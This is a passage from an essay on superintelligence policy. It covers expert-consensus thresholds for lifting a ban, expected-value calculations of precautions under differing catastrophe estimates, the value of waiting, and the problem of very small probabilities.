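The share of experts who must agree matters just as much. Suppose 15% of the chosen experts think that no superintelligence could ever be safe. A rule requiring 80% agreement could still be met, but one requiring 90% never would be, whatever the other experts learned. Scientists normally describe a consensus after it has formed, without setting a percentage, but a law that lifts a ban once experts agree has to set one or name a body to decide whether they agree.

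Eight weeks of debate did little to bring the sceptical and concerned forecasters together, so more argument alone probably won't produce a consensus, but new evidence might. Climate scientists came to agree about warming as their models passed tests and separate measurements gave consistent results. The equivalent for AI would be a theory of how models acquire goals that repeatedly predicts, in advance, which ones will misbehave. But if Yudkowsky is right that success with weaker AI is little evidence about AI that can take over, some experts could reasonably reject even that record, and the disagreement could continue indefinitely.

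The opposite rule, which lets companies build superintelligence until experts agree that it is dangerous, also gives a minority a veto, because a small group of optimists can keep development going indefinitely. As with any inductive risk, the choice between the two rules depends on whether it would be worse to allow dangerous development or to block safe development. Governments could limit either veto by choosing the experts and the required evidence in advance, and by reviewing the rule every few years.

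Dean Ball, who had helped write the White House's 2025 plan for AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was hardly a ban in the usual sense, since it asked developers for adequate safety measures before they built something they themselves said might cause extinction. A short statement can reasonably settle a principle and leave the procedure to a later law. Ball's objection becomes much stronger if supporters treat the statement as a finished rule, because a regulator would need to know, among other things, whether a training run might produce a superintelligence before the run began.

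Amodei's worry about authoritarian states counts against a ban in only one country. Zvi points out that Amodei might or might not want a pause that included everyone. A worldwide ban would need inspections of large data centres, and critics fear that the body enforcing it would become too powerful. Supporters answer that governments already control nuclear material without ruling the world, and that large data centres are hard to hide. Inspections may work while training needs enormous numbers of chips, but they will become harder if better methods reduce that number.

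Public support is easier to measure than scientific consensus. In a poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. But superhuman AI would affect everyone on Earth, and opinion in other countries may be quite different.

### What a precaution is worth

A decision can sometimes avoid the dispute about probability altogether. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, and r the fraction of the risk that a measure removes. The measure is worth its cost C if:

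p × r × L > C

After the eight-week debate, the median estimate of p was 20% among the concerned forecasters and 0.12% among the sceptics. A measure that removes 1% of the risk breaks even at a cost of 0.2% of L for the concerned group (0.20 × 0.01) and 0.0012% of L for the sceptics (0.0012 × 0.01). These limits differ by a factor of about 167. The dispute over p affects whether a measure is worth taking only if its cost falls between them.

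Suppose both groups value the loss at $10 quadrillion, roughly 80 years of the world's present output. The measures and costs below are invented.

| Measure | Risk removed | Cost | Worth at p = 20% | Worth at p = 0.12% | Who should accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports | 1% | $20 billion | $20 trillion | $120 billion | Both |
| One-year delay by all developers | 1% | $3 trillion | $20 trillion | $120 billion | Concerned group only |
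| Worldwide ban for decades | 50% | $100 trillion | $1,000 trillion | $6 trillion | Concerned group only |
| Delay in one country that others ignore | 0.01% | $500 billion | $200 billion | $1.2 billion | Neither |

Even people who give catastrophe a 20% chance should therefore reject an expensive measure that barely reduces the risk. If Anthropic's six-week delay cost $1 billion, it would be worthwhile even for a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.12%, provided that it removed one part in 12,000 of the risk.

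The two groups may also disagree about r and L. A sceptic who thinks companies would fix dangerous faults anyway will expect a new law to remove very little risk. Someone who counts all the people who might live in future could set L 1,000 times higher, which would make the one-year delay worth $120 trillion even at the sceptics' probability.

### Learning, lost benefits and harm that nobody can undo

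The formula treats a precaution as a one-time decision, but the main reason to wait is often to decide later with better information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the prospect of learning more counts in favour of waiting when a choice is irreversible. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but if it floods the valley now, it can't reverse that decision when it learns more about what was there.

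To see how much waiting might be worth, let safe superintelligence be worth 100 units, a catastrophe −1,000 and never building it 0. Waiting ten years loses a tenth of the benefit. Researchers use the time to develop a test that catches a fraction c of dangerous designs and never rejects a safe one, and developers build only what passes:

value of waiting = (1 − p) × 90 − p × (1 − c) × 1,000

At p = 20%, building immediately is worth −120, and waiting for a perfect test is worth 72. If the test detects only half of the dangerous designs, waiting and then building is worth −28, which is worse than never building. It has to detect at least 64% of them for waiting and then building to be as good as never building. At p = 0.12%, building immediately is worth about 98.7, while waiting for even a perfect test is worth only 89.9. Sceptics with these values should still wait for a perfect test if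 the delay reduces the benefit by no more than about 1.2%.

So the concerned group also has to ask what anyone would learn during a delay. Amodei's case for slowing down depends on his belief that researchers can learn a great deal from current models in a year or two. A fixed delay makes little sense for people who agree with Yudkowsky about the first critical try, because they expect c to be low. They should prefer a ban with no end date, or a delay spent on something other than testing weaker AI.

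Delaying the benefits of AI can also cause deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Around 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it causes. If the risk of extinction is 20%, removing less than half of one per cent of that risk would be enough, but if it is 0.12%, the delay would have to remove more than 60% of it. Delay would cause fewer deaths if specialised medical AI can deliver most of the cures, as many supporters of a ban on superintelligence expect.

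Extinction is irreversible, while a government can lift a ban. This is a reason to accept greater sacrifices for a delay, but only after subtracting the harms of the delay from its benefits. The people who die during a delay are also lost for good. A delay might let a dictatorship gain a permanent lead, a danger that Amodei and Lifland both take seriously and part of the reason Lifland's proposal includes a plan for the case where China refuses to cooperate. It might also let chips and ideas accumulate, so that progress is dangerously sudden when it resumes.

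### Where the calculation breaks down

Very small probabilities can determine the result of the calculation. Suppose L includes 10 quadrillion future lives. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, yet nobody can tell a reduction that small from no reduction. The same argument can count against a delay, because there is some tiny chance that a delay would cause extinction, for instance by leaving people without an AI that could have stopped an engineered plague. The decision would then depend on which of two invented probabilities was larger.

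Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a fixed limit, such as one in a million. That rules out the most absurd cases, but a large danger can be divided into many small ones that each fall below the limit. Others would put a ceiling on L, so that beyond some point further deaths hardly count. Neither remedy is very satisfying. They also don't remove the dispute about AI, because 0.12% is well above such a limit, and most people would refuse to board a plane with that chance of crashing.

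A government that wants one figure for p might average the two groups' estimates, but its policy can depend on which average it uses. With the ordinary average, about 10%, the one-year delay in the table is worth $10 trillion, which is more than its $3 trillion cost. With the halfway point in bits, 1.7%, the same delay is worth $1.7 trillion, which is less than its cost. Critics of Elga's equal weight view would also reject equal weights here, and adding a third group would change the result again.

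When the two groups disagree about a measure, legislators can still look for a less burdensome version, or make the measure conditional on a finding that sceptics consider unlikely. As with any if-then commitment, the sceptics would then expect very little burden, provided that both groups trust whoever decides whether the condition has been met.
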